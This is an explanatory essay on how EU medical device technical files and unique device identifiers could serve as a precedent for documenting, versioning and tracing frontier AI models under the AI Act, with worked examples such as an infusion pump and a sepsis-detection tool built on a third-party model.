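# Medical Device Technical Files and Unique Device Identifiers as a Precedent for Tracing Frontier AI Models

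## Background: device records, and what it would mean to trace a model

Almost every medical device sold in the European Union, from tongue depressors to pacemakers, has a trail of records. The manufacturer keeps a technical file showing how it designed and tested the device. It marks the product with a standard code, the unique device identifier (UDI), and registers it in EUDAMED, the EU's central device database. It then keeps collecting evidence about the device for as long as people use it. If a pacemaker's battery fails early, an investigator should be able to use these records to identify the design and batch, and then find the other patients who have the same part.

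Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, keep some of the same kinds of records, and EU law now requires several of them. But no standard identifier follows a model from training into use as a UDI follows a pacemaker. Device law is an obvious place to look for one because it already covers software and links design documents to products in use. It fits models awkwardly, though, because a pacemaker is in one patient at a time, while anyone who holds a model file can copy it at no cost and alter it within hours.

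### Who keeps the records, and who checks them

The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). It covers any instrument, implant, software or other article that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. Coverage depends on that intention. A phone app that counts steps is not covered, for example, but much the same code would be if the seller marketed the app for detecting heart disease.

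A device's manufacturer is whoever markets it under their own name, whether they make it themselves or have somebody else design or make it. A company that buys finished thermometers from a contract factory and prints its brand on them is therefore the legal manufacturer and has all of a manufacturer's duties. The EU's AI Act defines the "provider" of a model in nearly the same way.

Most of the duties depend on "placing on the market", which is the first supply of a device in the EU in the course of business, whether for money or free. This happens separately for every unit, so a factory that ships ten thousand pacemakers of one design places ten thousand devices on the market. Article 5 permits this only if the device complies with the regulation when installed, maintained and used in line with its intended purpose. That condition is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because its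 maker doesn't sell it for a particular purpose.

The MDR sorts devices into four risk classes. Class I includes simple devices such as wheelchairs, class IIa hearing aids, class IIb ventilators, and class III pacemakers and heart valves. For most class I devices, the manufacturer declares compliance itself. Devices in higher classes need a certificate from a notified body, such as one of Germany's TÜV organisations. Notified bodies are private organisations that a member state has designated to assess devices and audit their makers. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a government agency, does the equivalent work.

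### Why the EU replaced its first device laws

*The Origins of Regulations for Pharmaceutical Products and Medical Devices* (Fraser, Redberg and Melvin, 2025) traces much of European device regulation to industry. In 1976, after US recalls of its Xytron pacemaker, Medtronic sent its European legal director to several health ministries, where he found that most did not know what a device recall was. The recalls eventually covered more than 40,000 pacemakers. Medtronic and its competitors formed a trade association, pressed for common European rules, and got them in a 1990 directive for powered implants and a 1993 directive for most other devices. With a certificate from one notified body, a manufacturer could then put the CE mark on its product and sell it in every member state.

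Medical disasters pushed in the same direction, and one shows why a record has to name the exact version of a product. In 1978 the maker of the Björk-Shiley heart valve began welding a strut to the valve ring at an angle of 70 degrees instead of 60. The rate of strut fractures rose from 0.6% to 3.9%. The company called the failures an anomaly and kept selling the modified valve outside the United States. About 800 of the 86,000 people who received one of these valves died of mechanical failures.

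The directives set weak requirements for evidence. A manufacturer could rely on clinical data from another device if it showed that the two were "equivalent", and Fraser and colleagues report that some devices reached the market in the early years with no clinical material at all. Surgical meshes were approved as equivalent to products that had already left the market or had a different design. Large metal-on-metal hip joints were approved by the same route without large trials, and Australia's national joint registry was the first to detect the damage they did. The hip failures and the fraud at the French breast implant maker PIP gave urgency to a revision that the Commission had begun in 2008.

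The resulting MDR of 2017 kept the notified bodies but required more clinical evidence and closer oversight. It also introduced the UDI, which the directives had lacked. Lawmakers postponed full implementation during the COVID-19 pandemic and then again until 2027. The European Union has also continued to amend the text, and the current consolidated version dates from 19 July 2026.

### One device from design to withdrawal

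The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a paper by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop on what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, follows an invented product through the whole US procedure. The product is software that helps a robotic arm draw blood. A neural network finds a suitable vein in an image and directs the arm to it.

The developers first document their training data and algorithms in a quality management system, a set of procedures and records that inspectors can check. They skip animal tests because the software automates a familiar procedure. They then run trials at 15 facilities with 50 patients each, aiming to prove 98% accuracy and shorter waiting times. Their application to the FDA contains the results, the intended uses and limits, and a change control plan, which lists future changes they may make without a new approval. The device goes on sale with its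 UDI. After someone reports a safety incident, the FDA inspects the company's premises and internal emails. It also reviews a 1% sample of patient data every six months and can order a recall.

In the EU the same software would leave a similar trail under different names. The design and trial evidence would go into the technical file. A notified body would assess the file, audit the company and issue a certificate, and one code for the device family would link the certificate to the file. The manufacturer would register the product in EUDAMED and display the full UDI, which also identifies the version, on an easily accessible screen. It would also have to run post-market surveillance and report serious incidents to national authorities. If the software proved dangerous, a withdrawal would stop further supply and a recall would take it back from the clinics that already had it. Manufacturers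 must keep the technical file for at least ten years after placing the last unit on the market, or at least fifteen for implants.

### How a developer makes a frontier model, and what others do with it

A language model consists of weights, usually many billions of numbers, and a fairly short program that runs them. In pre-training, the weights start out random, and the developer's software repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous collection. In later stages, the developer makes the model useful by training it on examples of good answers, then letting it attempt tasks and reinforcing whatever scores well.

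While building a model, the developer saves snapshots, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment. A single project can produce hundreds. Usually one goes on sale, and a retrained one may replace it some months later under the same product name.

Many developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access through an interface (API) that lets the customer's software send text to the model and receive text back. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. Either way, a business that builds on the model will normally add a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before each user's messages. Changing the system prompt can turn a tutor into a sales agent with no change to the weights.

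People who hold a model's weights can change it much more extensively, and the result is a derivative. The common methods of making derivatives leave very different traces.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, specialised dataset. It may rewrite the whole file or produce an adapter, a small set of corrections loaded alongside the original. For example, a square table of weights W with 8,192 rows holds 67 million numbers. A typical adapter supplies two thin tables, A and B, and the computer uses W + BA in place of W. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 262,000 numbers, 0.4% as many as W. Somebody can therefore publish a substantially different model as a tiny file that contains none of the parent's weights.

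Compression stores each weight less precisely. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The compressed model behaves much like the original, although almost none of the bytes in its file are the same.

Merging combines two models of the same shape. The simplest method averages each pair of corresponding weights: new weight = a × (weight from the first model) + (1 − a) × (weight from the second model), with a between 0 and 1. The merged model has two parents, each of which may itself be a merge.

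Distillation trains a new model on the answers of an old one. The new model can have a different size and design, and it gains abilities from the old model without copying any of its weights. Distillation does not require the old model's file, since API access can be enough.

### Four questions for any tracing system

Whatever form the records take, somebody investigating a harmful device or model needs them to answer four questions.

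A nurse can scan the code on an infusion pump and learn its maker and model. A chatbot user typically sees only a brand name, which doesn't identify the model snapshot or the system prompt. Anyone can rename a downloaded model file, so its name isn't reliable identification either.

Tracing what a device was made from means identifying its design, materials and suppliers, while for a model it means identifying the training data and, increasingly, other models. The mesh manufacturers accounted for this badly when they relied on predecessors of a different design.

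A recall depends on knowing where the product is now. A hospital can locate a pump from its stock records. A developer that serves its model only through an API also knows where the weights are, unless they have been stolen, though it may know little about the products its customers have built with the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, it has no list of the copies.

To show what a device or model has done, records have to connect an event to a version. Investigators could interpret the fracture rates of the two Björk-Shiley designs only because they could tell which patient had which valve. An incident report that names a chatbot but not the snapshot behind it is of limited use, particularly if the developer has since replaced that snapshot.

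### Earlier comparisons with AI

The AI Now Institute, a US research group, has collected proposals dating back to 2017 for an "FDA for AI", which would regulate AI like medicine. Most of them concern permission to sell and contain little about tracing. Three other bodies of work are more detailed and more relevant to tracing.

Microsoft invited experts from eight regulated fields to draw lessons for testing AI. The resulting report, *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, concludes that strict testing before sale, as in medical devices, gives strong assurance but costs a lot and adapts slowly. The device study, *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* by legal scholars Aboy and Minssen, presents testing as a task for the product's whole life, with baseline measurements before sale and evidence from real use afterwards. In an interview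 for the accompanying podcast, *AI Testing and Evaluation* by Sullivan, Carpenter and colleagues, Minssen says that devices whose algorithms keep changing need monitoring that detects the changes and fast communication between developer and regulator. He adds that evidence from use could justify a lower risk class as well as a higher one. Both ideas depend on knowing which version produced the evidence.

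The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) looks mainly at drugs, and it is sceptical about applying the FDA's method to base models, because nobody can list all their possible harms in advance. Safety and effectiveness are easiest to test in a finished application with a known use. The institute still wants developers to document base models and their training data, because those who evaluate the applications need that information. It also warns that the origin of an AI system's components is hard to establish, which makes action after sale harder than it is for drugs. The study's chapter *Lessons from the FDA Model* calls traceability in AI "an underexplored field" and notes that ordinary software needed heavy investment before it had decent systems for managing changes.

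The Ada Lovelace Institute is more confident, concluding from a literature review and interviews with 20 experts that the most capable models are at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk devices and more novel, and so deserve comparable scrutiny. It recommends that developers document their models and datasets and share planned modifications with downstream businesses, and that application providers disclose which model they use. It acknowledges that many of the interviewees may have favoured the FDA's approach from the start, and it leaves open whether recalling a foundation model is feasible.

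It also proposes UDIs for AI, but for the chips that train and run models. The reasoning is that chips are physical goods, advanced ones usually carry unique numbers already, and a regulator would only have to open a registry and update it whenever chips change hands. Such a registry could reveal that a company had gathered enough hardware for a large training run. It would help far less with the four questions, because a chip's serial number does not end up in the weights, and the finished file can run on other machines. An identifier for the model itself, tied to records like the EU's, goes well beyond what the institute proposed.

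## The technical file and its counterpart for AI models

An investigator who has identified a device from its code still needs the technical file to learn how the manufacturer designed and tested it. The AI Act has required similar documentation for general-purpose models since August 2025. This documentation covers many of the same topics, but it has less detail on tests and failures, and fewer people can see it.

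### What a device's file contains

The European Union's *Annex II Technical Documentation* (2017) requires a manufacturer to begin the technical file with a description of the device. For a hospital infusion pump, which pushes a drug into a vein at a set rate, the description covers what the pump is for, who will use it, which patients and conditions it suits, and when it should not be used. It also lists the Basic UDI-DI (the code for the device family), every variant the manufacturer plans to sell, the key parts, and the raw materials that go into those parts or touch the body.

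Next, the manufacturer gives an overview of the pump's previous generations and of similar devices on the market. This is the closest the file comes to a record of the pump's lineage, and the annex requires nothing more detailed. The manufacturer then adds all the labels and instructions, in the languages of the countries where it plans to sell.

The part on design and manufacturing is more demanding. It must explain the stages of the design and include complete specifications for the production process, evidence that the process works, and the final tests on finished products. It must also identify every site where design or manufacturing takes place, including those of suppliers and subcontractors. If a batch of pump motors stalls, the file should help an investigator find the factory that made them.

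Annex I of the MDR lists general safety and performance requirements, and the technical file must account for each one. For instance, a device that delivers a substance must prevent or indicate dangerous errors in the amount. To show that a pump does this, its manufacturer names the alarm standard it followed, the test it ran, and the exact document that holds the result. If a requirement doesn't apply, the manufacturer explains why.

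Risk management starts with what could go wrong, such as a software fault that makes the pump deliver ten times the intended dose. The manufacturer estimates how likely and how harmful the fault is, adds protection such as an independent flow sensor, and weighs the remaining risk against the pump's benefits.

The annex requires the manufacturer to support all of this with test results and critical analyses. For software, the manufacturer must describe the development process and show that it validated the program as used in the finished device, on every hardware configuration and operating system named in the instructions. The manufacturer may skip a new test if it justifies the decision, for example because it already tested identical materials in an earlier version. The guide to technical files from Team-NB (2026), the European association of notified bodies, includes a section on reusing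 evidence from previous assessments.

Annex III also requires a plan for the years after sale. The plan must cover how the manufacturer will collect complaints, incident reports and published findings, the thresholds at which it will reconsider its risk analysis, and the tools it will use to trace affected devices.

### How the file gets written and kept

Manufacturers build up the technical file during a project, through their quality management system. Article 10 of the European Union's device regulation requires them to set up this system and keep improving it. The system must include procedures for choosing and supervising suppliers, managing changes, and checking that each device has the right UDI.

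Suppose the pump's manufacturer changes its battery supplier. An engineer fills in a change request and lists the documents that the new battery affects. Colleagues repeat the battery-life and overheating tests, revise the risk analysis and approve the new drawings, giving each document a version number and a date. The technical file refers to these controlled documents, so updating it mostly means replacing references. At least one qualified person must be responsible for keeping the file current, and the company may not penalise that person for doing the job properly.

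The ten-year retention period starts when the last unit is sold, so the manufacturer of a pump sold from 2020 to 2032 must keep its file until at least 2042. During that time, national authorities can demand the whole file or a summary, and can require free samples of the device. If the authorities have reason to believe that the device injured someone, they must, on request, help that person or their insurer get the documents, within limits that protect personal data and intellectual property. A notified body sees the file before the device is sold if the device's risk class requires it.

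### What a model's provider writes down

The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online text of the AI Act rule that includes the July 2026 amendments, requires providers of general-purpose models to write two documents and keep them up to date. One is technical documentation for national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The other is for downstream providers, the businesses that build the model into their own AI systems. Providers must also publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy.

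The document for regulators follows the European Union's *Annex XI* (2024). It starts with a general description of the model, including its intended tasks, the kinds of system that can include it, its acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, number of weights, inputs and outputs, and licence. A more detailed part covers the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the data, the computing resources used, and the energy consumption.

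The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the information downstream providers get. Much of the general description is the same, and it adds practical details such as the maximum size of inputs and the versions of related software. It leaves out training methods, computing and energy use, and test results, although Article 53 requires information that gives downstream providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations.

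Providers of models with systemic risk must document more. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that frontier models generally exceed. These providers must describe how they evaluated the model and what they found. They must also cover any adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and any alignment or fine-tuning.

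Much of the practical detail comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary route to compliance whose final text the European Commission (2025) published in July. A provider that doesn't sign has to satisfy the Commission in some other way. The Code's Transparency chapter contains the Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which combines both annexes in one questionnaire. The form also has fields for a unique model name, a list of public versions, and the names of any general-purpose models that the provider modified to make this one. Downstream providers should receive the items meant for them without asking, but regulators get theirs only after the AI Office sends a request stating its legal basis and purpose.

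Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, the provider must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases the model, or shortly afterward in some cases. The report describes the model and its versions, explains how the provider intends it to behave, and justifies the decision that its risks are acceptable. It must also state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For its most capable models, the provider generally has to update the report at least every six months. The Model Report is the closest of these documents to a device's technical file, because it contains an argument for safety and the regulator receives the report without having to ask.

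Article 53 sets no retention period. Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU needs a representative there, who must keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. Signatories of the Code promise to keep old versions of the completed form for the same time. Both periods start with the model's first release, whereas the device rule counts ten years from when the last device is placed on the market. If a provider offers a model from 2026 to 2034, and no later version counts as a new model, it may discard the records in 2036, two years after it stops offering the model, while the device rule would require it to keep them until 2044.

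A provider that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare either document, unless the model has systemic risk.

### The two files field by field

Neither law maps one file onto the other, so the pairings in this table are a matter of judgement.

| | Device technical file | Any general-purpose model | Added for systemic risk |
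|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Medical purpose, users, patients, contra-indications | Intended tasks, suitable systems, acceptable use policy | Intended behaviour, including refusals |
| Earlier generations | Overview | Parent models, if any; list of public versions | Differences from the provider's other models |
| Training data | Nearest match: raw materials and supplier sites | Types, sources, amounts, selection, filtering | High-level summary |
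| Compute | Nearest match: production process | Operations, training time, energy | Nothing further |
| Intermediate snapshots | Nearest match: design stages | No entry | No entry |
| Later training stages | Nearest match: final production steps and tests | Main stages and methods | Alignment and fine-tuning |
| Known failures | Risk analysis, test results with critical analyses, plan for collecting complaints and incidents | Evaluation results, with no minimum detail | Evaluation methods, results and limitations; adversarial tests |

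A pump has few enough raw materials to list individually, but a frontier model's training text runs to trillions of words, so the form lists categories of data, such as web crawls, licensed collections and user data. An investigator could learn from the form that a provider trained the model on customers' conversations, but couldn't check whether a particular document was in the training data.

Compute has no real equivalent in a device file, because regulators don't judge a pump by the electricity used to make it. In a model's file, compute is useful partly as a check on other entries. For many language models, training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of text fragments processed. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion fragments would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If the provider reported three times as much, the model would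 be over the systemic-risk threshold, and a regulator could ask what the other two thirds was used for. Long reinforcement learning could be a legitimate explanation. The formula is also only approximate, and for designs that use a fraction of their weights at a time, N must count only that fraction.

The annexes' clearest omission is that they don't require the provider to list or keep intermediate snapshots, even though a harmful trait could have appeared between any two of them. Device law wouldn't completely fill this gap, because it doesn't require a pump manufacturer to keep every prototype either. But it does require that a reader be able to understand the design stages, and for AI models that rule could become a dated list of the main snapshots, with the changes between them and the test results for each.

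Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests during later training, and a fairly small amount of later training can change the model's behaviour a lot. A description of the main stages will normally show that the developer used reinforcement learning, but it need not show which tasks were rewarded, much as a pump's file might mention calibration without giving the settings. Under the Code, a company that fine-tunes another company's model and becomes the provider of the result documents only its own modification, so an investigator may need files from both companies.

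The difference is greatest for known failures. Article 53 requires every provider to document its evaluation results, unless the open-source exemption applies, but the part of Annex XI that covers all models sets no minimum for those results. A provider could meet the wording with a handful of favourable benchmarks. A pump manufacturer has to include all the tests it used to show compliance and explain any it didn't run. The AI Act comes closer to this for models with systemic risk, whose providers must explain their criteria, their metrics and how they looked for limitations. The businesses building on these models have no specific right to the results, though many developers publish some of them voluntarily.

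### Whether a file can work without an intended purpose

A flow error of 5% hardly matters when a pump is delivering saline, but it could matter a lot when the pump is delivering a potent heart drug. The manufacturer can call the pump accurate enough only because it has said what the pump is for. A general-purpose model has many uses, including some its provider never considered, so one can reasonably doubt that any file could show the model to be safe.

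Device law avoids the problem because Recital 19 of the European Union's regulation excludes general-purpose software, even when somebody uses it in a healthcare setting. A spreadsheet therefore needs no technical file when a nurse uses it to calculate doses. The AI Act defines "intended purpose" in terms of a specific context and conditions of use, but only for AI systems. For models, Annex XI requires only the intended tasks, which a provider can describe as loosely as "a variety of language tasks".

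The objection is right about proof of safety in general, but it applies much less to tracing. An investigator can use a record of a model's training data, parent model, versions and test results even if nobody has agreed what the model is for. The parts of a device file that depend on a purpose are the safety requirements, the weighing of benefits against risks, and the clinical evaluation.

A safety argument can be made without specifying a product's purpose if it starts from particular harms. The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires a model's provider to assess four dangers, whatever customers do with the model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. Device law has a limited precedent for this approach, since the MDR covers certain products, such as coloured contact lenses, that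 may have no medical benefit to weigh against their risks. Common specifications for these products deal with risk management and, where necessary, clinical evidence of safety.

Starting from harms has a weakness: the list will be short. A chatbot that suggests the wrong dose for one patient falls outside all four dangers. Someone still has to show that the model is safe for a particular medical use, and EU law gives that task to whoever sells it for that use.

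### A medical device built on another company's model

Suppose a small German company sells emergency departments software that reads a patient's notes and warns when they suggest sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software sends the notes through an API to a general-purpose model run by an American developer. Only the German company sells its product for diagnosis, so it has to write a technical file and the developer doesn't.

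That file must cover the model as a part of the device. To be useful, its description of the key elements would name the exact model snapshot and the system prompt. Under its quality system, the company would have to select and control the developer as a supplier. The MDR requires validation of software as used in the finished device, so the company would have to test this snapshot with this system prompt, on notes like those it will process in practice. A high score on a general medical benchmark wouldn't be enough. It is less clear whether the developer's data centres count as supplier sites for design and manufacturing, because the wording fits a motor factory much better, though it is broad enough to include them.

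If the software's risk class requires a notified body, the product will normally also be a high-risk AI system under the AI Act. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), joint guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and AI Board, explains how the two laws combine. According to OpenRegulatory's commentary, *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), the AI Act doesn't change a device's risk class, and manufacturers can build the Act's requirements into their existing quality system and technical file, provided they meet both laws in full. The sepsis company could therefore keep a single file. Under Annex IV of the AI Act, which lists the documentation for high-risk systems, the company would have to explain in that file how it used or modified any model that a third party had trained.

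The company depends on the developer for that. The European Commission's *Recital 101* cites downstream providers' obligations "under this or other regulations" as a reason for the Annex XII information, and those regulations include the MDR. The company will learn the type and origin of the training data, the input limits and the acceptable use policy, which may itself restrict medical uses. It won't automatically receive the Model Report or the results of the developer's safety tests. If it needs more information to comply, a developer that has signed the Code should normally answer its request within 14 days. The notified body is in an even weaker position, because it isn't among the recipients of the Annex XI documentation and has to judge the device on whatever the company obtained.

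If the developer changes the snapshot behind an API name but keeps the name, the sepsis software changes too, without anyone at the company touching it. The company's test results then no longer describe the current product. As the manufacturer, the company is responsible for design changes, so it would have to notice the update, repeat the affected tests and revise the file. The developer must keep its Annex XII information current, but neither Article 53 nor Annex XII requires it to warn customers in advance or keep the old snapshot running. The joint guidance covers predetermined changes, as Al-Faruque reported in *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products* (2025), but a manufacturer can hardly predetermine a change that another company makes on its own schedule.

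The company can protect itself by using a fixed snapshot, if the developer offers one, and by negotiating a long notice period before the developer retires it. If testing a replacement takes nine months and the developer gives six months' notice, the product will be unavailable for three. The company could also run an open model on its own servers and keep the same version for as long as it likes. But if that model falls under the open-source exemption, its provider does not have to give the company the Annex XII information.

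Retiring a model also makes accidents harder to investigate. Suppose the software misses a patient's sepsis in 2029, and the developer has deleted the snapshot by the time a court takes up the case in 2031. The documents should still exist, but nobody can run the patient's notes through the same model again. An authority investigating a faulty pump can demand a sample from the manufacturer, but neither Article 53 nor the Model Documentation Form requires a provider to preserve a model's weights.

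### What changes in 2028

Many of the AI Act's requirements for this case do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk AI in medical devices and other regulated products to 2 August 2028. The requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, apply from 2 December 2027. Lawmakers attributed the delay to a lack of technical standards and national authorities. Article 53 already applies, so the sepsis company is entitled to its Annex XII information.

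Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The rule covers general-purpose models, including those under open licences. For medical devices, it takes effect in August 2028.

Device makers may never get the full benefit of the AI Act's rule on supplier agreements. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, includes a new provision that lets the Commission limit some duties where a product law such as the MDR already gives equal protection. The provision covers the articles on technical documentation, quality systems and supplier agreements, among others, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the limits. Limiting the documentation duty would probably do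 little harm, since the MDR's own file covers much of the same material. But the MDR only makes the manufacturer control its suppliers and doesn't oblige a software supplier to hand over information. If the Commission treated the two supplier rules as equivalent, a device maker would lose its best legal means of finding out what it had built into its product.

The amendments also clarify a grace period for systems already on sale. If a manufacturer lawfully puts even one unit of a type and model on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A sepsis tool that goes on sale in 2027 could avoid the requirements for years. To rely on the grace period in 2030, its maker might have to show that the tool is still the same type and model, which will be difficult if its file names an API rather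 than a model snapshot.

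## How the identifier is built, and what a model identifier would have to name

A technical file helps an investigator only if they know which device it describes. The Basic UDI-DI identifies the device family, and the UDI narrows this to the batch or single unit. A similar identifier for AI models would have to name the model family, the snapshot, the configuration in which a company runs it, and the running instance. Current commercial model names identify the snapshot at best.

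### Three codes for one pump

A manufacturer of hospital infusion pumps gives one Basic UDI-DI to all its pumps that share a purpose, risk class and essential design. This code appears in the notified body's certificate, the manufacturer's declaration of conformity and EUDAMED. According to the *Guidance on Basic UDI-DI Assignment* from MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, the code does not appear on anything a hospital can buy.

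The UDI-DI identifies one version or model of the pump, and anyone can use it to look up the product in the database. Each level of packaging has its own, so a single pump and a carton of ten have different UDI-DIs. The UDI-PI adds production details such as the batch, serial number, expiry date or software version.

Many devices can share one UDI. Annex VI of the European Union's regulation states that "unique" does not imply a serial number for every unit, and thousands of syringes from one batch may carry the same code. A hospital can still use that code to identify and throw away a bad batch. Pacemakers and other powered implants must have a serial number, while the manufacturer of a hip joint can choose between a serial number and a batch number.

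Manufacturers assign the codes themselves but must follow the coding standard of an issuing entity designated by the Commission. The issuing entities include GS1, which also runs the numbering system behind supermarket barcodes; HIBCC, which specialises in healthcare; and ICCBBA, whose standard covers blood and tissue products. GS1 gives each company a prefix, to which the company adds its own product numbers, so two manufacturers can number their products independently without using the same code.

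### Reading a code and checking it

IMDRF's *Unique Device Identification system (UDI system) Application Guide* (2018), a draft from an international forum of device regulators, contains this sample in the GS1 format:

`(01)09506000117843(11)141231(17)201231(10)1234AB(21)5678CD`

Each number in brackets identifies the data that follows it. The UDI-DI follows (01), and the rest is the UDI-PI: a production date of 31 December 2014, an expiry date of 31 December 2020, batch 1234AB and serial number 5678CD. HIBCC codes start with a plus sign and ICCBBA codes usually start with an equals sign, so a scanner can identify which standard a code uses.

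The last digit of a GS1 number is a check digit, which a computer calculates from the others. Take the 13 digits 0950600013435. Multiply them alternately by 3 and 1, starting with 3, and add the results:

0 + 9 + 15 + 0 + 18 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 3 + 3 + 12 + 3 + 15 = 78

The check digit brings the total up to the next multiple of ten. Here it is 2, and the full number is 09506000134352. If a nurse types 7 instead of the 4, the sum becomes 87 and the check digit should be 3, so the computer rejects the entry. The method catches any single wrong digit but misses some swaps. For example, exchanging the first 5 with the 0 after it changes the sum to 68, which also requires a check digit of 2. The check digit also doesn't prevent forgery, since anyone can calculate a valid one for a pump that doesn't exist.

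The label carries the UDI both as a barcode and as plain text. If only one fits, the label carries the barcode, except on devices for home use, which carry the text. Reusable instruments generally need the code on the instrument itself, in a form that survives every cleaning.

### Why a software code never identifies a copy

Software has no surface to print on, so Annex VI requires the UDI in plain text on an easily accessible screen, such as a start-up screen or "about" page. No barcode is necessary. Software without a screen, such as a program that converts scans between formats, must be able to transmit its UDI through an API. The API rule would suit AI models well, because most businesses reach them that way.

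The software's version number goes into the UDI-PI, where a pump would have its batch or serial number. Under *UDI Assignment to Medical Device Software* (2018), guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), minor revisions such as bug fixes get a new UDI-PI, and more significant changes get a new UDI-DI. Copying the software changes neither, so the UDI identifies a version rather than an individual copy. If the German company from the earlier example installs release 4.2.1 of its sepsis software in 60 hospitals, all 60 installations display the same UDI. The company can find the installations through its customer records, but it can't distinguish them by UDI.

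Another device rule that fits AI products covers machines that hospitals can order in many combinations. A CT scanner consists of a ring-shaped scanning unit, a table, a console and other parts. The whole scanner gets a UDI. Its UDI-DI covers a group of configurations described in the technical file, and its UDI-PI identifies the individual scanner. The manufacturer attaches the code to the part that the hospital is least likely to replace. According to IMDRF, a later component change does not require a new code unless it creates a new version of the scanner. Any component that is itself a device and is also sold separately has its own UDI.

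An AI product is also an assembly of a model, a system prompt, tools and filters. But the parts that companies replace most casually, such as the prompt, can change the product's behaviour as much as a new model would. An identifier attached to the most permanent part, as on a CT scanner, would not reflect those changes.

### What an AI code would have to identify

No official scheme sets out the levels of identity for AI models. The four here follow from how companies build and run them.

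Customers know the family level best, but it is the hardest to define. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, for example, consists of Sol, Terra and Luna, which differ in price and ability. A Basic UDI-DI groups devices by purpose, risk and design, so one certificate can cover the whole group. A shared brand name does not guarantee that models are similar in these ways, so developers would need a technical criterion, perhaps that all members come from the same pre-trained model.

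A snapshot is easier to define because its weights are fixed, and engineers already number many more snapshots than customers see. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a system that moves weights between machines during reinforcement learning. The system treats the weights from every training step as a new version and gives each version a whole number. Each full copy of a version is a "replica", which may be split across several machines in pieces called shards. A program can request a particular version or "latest", which the system converts into the current number. Tracking individual copies is therefore practical within one company's cluster.

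The deployed configuration is everything else that shapes the answers: the system prompt, the tools the model can use, the safety filters, and the settings that control randomness and how long the model reasons. It also includes routing, where software decides which of several models answers a message.

The last level is the running instance, such as one user's chat session. An instance differs from a copy of the weights, because a single copy on a server can answer many users at once, and the provider may send successive messages in one conversation to different servers. A pacemaker's serial number therefore has two possible counterparts in AI, one identifying the copy and the other the instance. Investigators looking into bad advice to a patient would need to find the conversation, but anyone withdrawing a dangerous model would have to locate its copies.

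### What today's model names leave out

Developers tell customers different things about how stable their model names are. The examples below come from Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, OpenAI's *Changelog* and Google's list of Gemini models.

| Name | What it refers to | What can change under the name |
|---|---|---|
| `claude-sonnet-4-6` | One fixed snapshot | Routing, safety classifiers, sampling |
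| `claude-sonnet-4-5` | The newest dated snapshot of that version | The snapshot |
| `gemini-3.5-flash` | A specific stable model | "Usually" nothing |
| `gemini-flash-latest` | The newest release of that type | The model, after two weeks' notice |
| `gpt-6-sol` | One released model | Image handling, in September 2026 |
| `chat-latest` | The newest model in ChatGPT | The model, regularly |

The form of a model name doesn't reliably show whether it will always refer to the same version. The two Claude names differ by a single digit, but the older one is an alias that can be moved to another version, while the newer one is fixed. Anthropic dropped dates from its names with the 4.6 generation and now warns customers not to mistake these undated names for aliases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that snapshots let customers lock in a version, but it lists only one snapshot, which has the same undated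 name as the model.

One snapshot may also have several names. The dated version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` on Anthropic's service, but Amazon's adds a prefix and a suffix, and Google's puts an @ before the date. An investigator comparing incident reports from all three would need a table matching the names.

An alias that moves from one snapshot to another is no use in a technical file. OpenAI introduced a `chat-latest` snapshot on 28 May 2026 and updated it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October, so the name referred to at least four snapshots in less than five months. OpenAI recommends other models for production use. Google gives two weeks' notice of a change, but the sepsis company would need months to test a replacement.

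A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. It advised customers to repeat their evaluations but kept the names. A similar fix to medical software would have required at least a new UDI-PI. Anthropic promises that the weights behind a model ID won't change, but acknowledges that updates to the surrounding infrastructure occasionally cause small differences in behaviour.

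Model names in consumer products leave out more. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in January 2026 the company rewrote the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make it more conversational. The same month, it reduced the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking and accidentally lowered the "Extended" setting too, which it restored on 4 February. For 25 days, users who chose extended thinking got less of it than before. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March, existing conversations continued on newer models, so one chat log can contain answers from two models.

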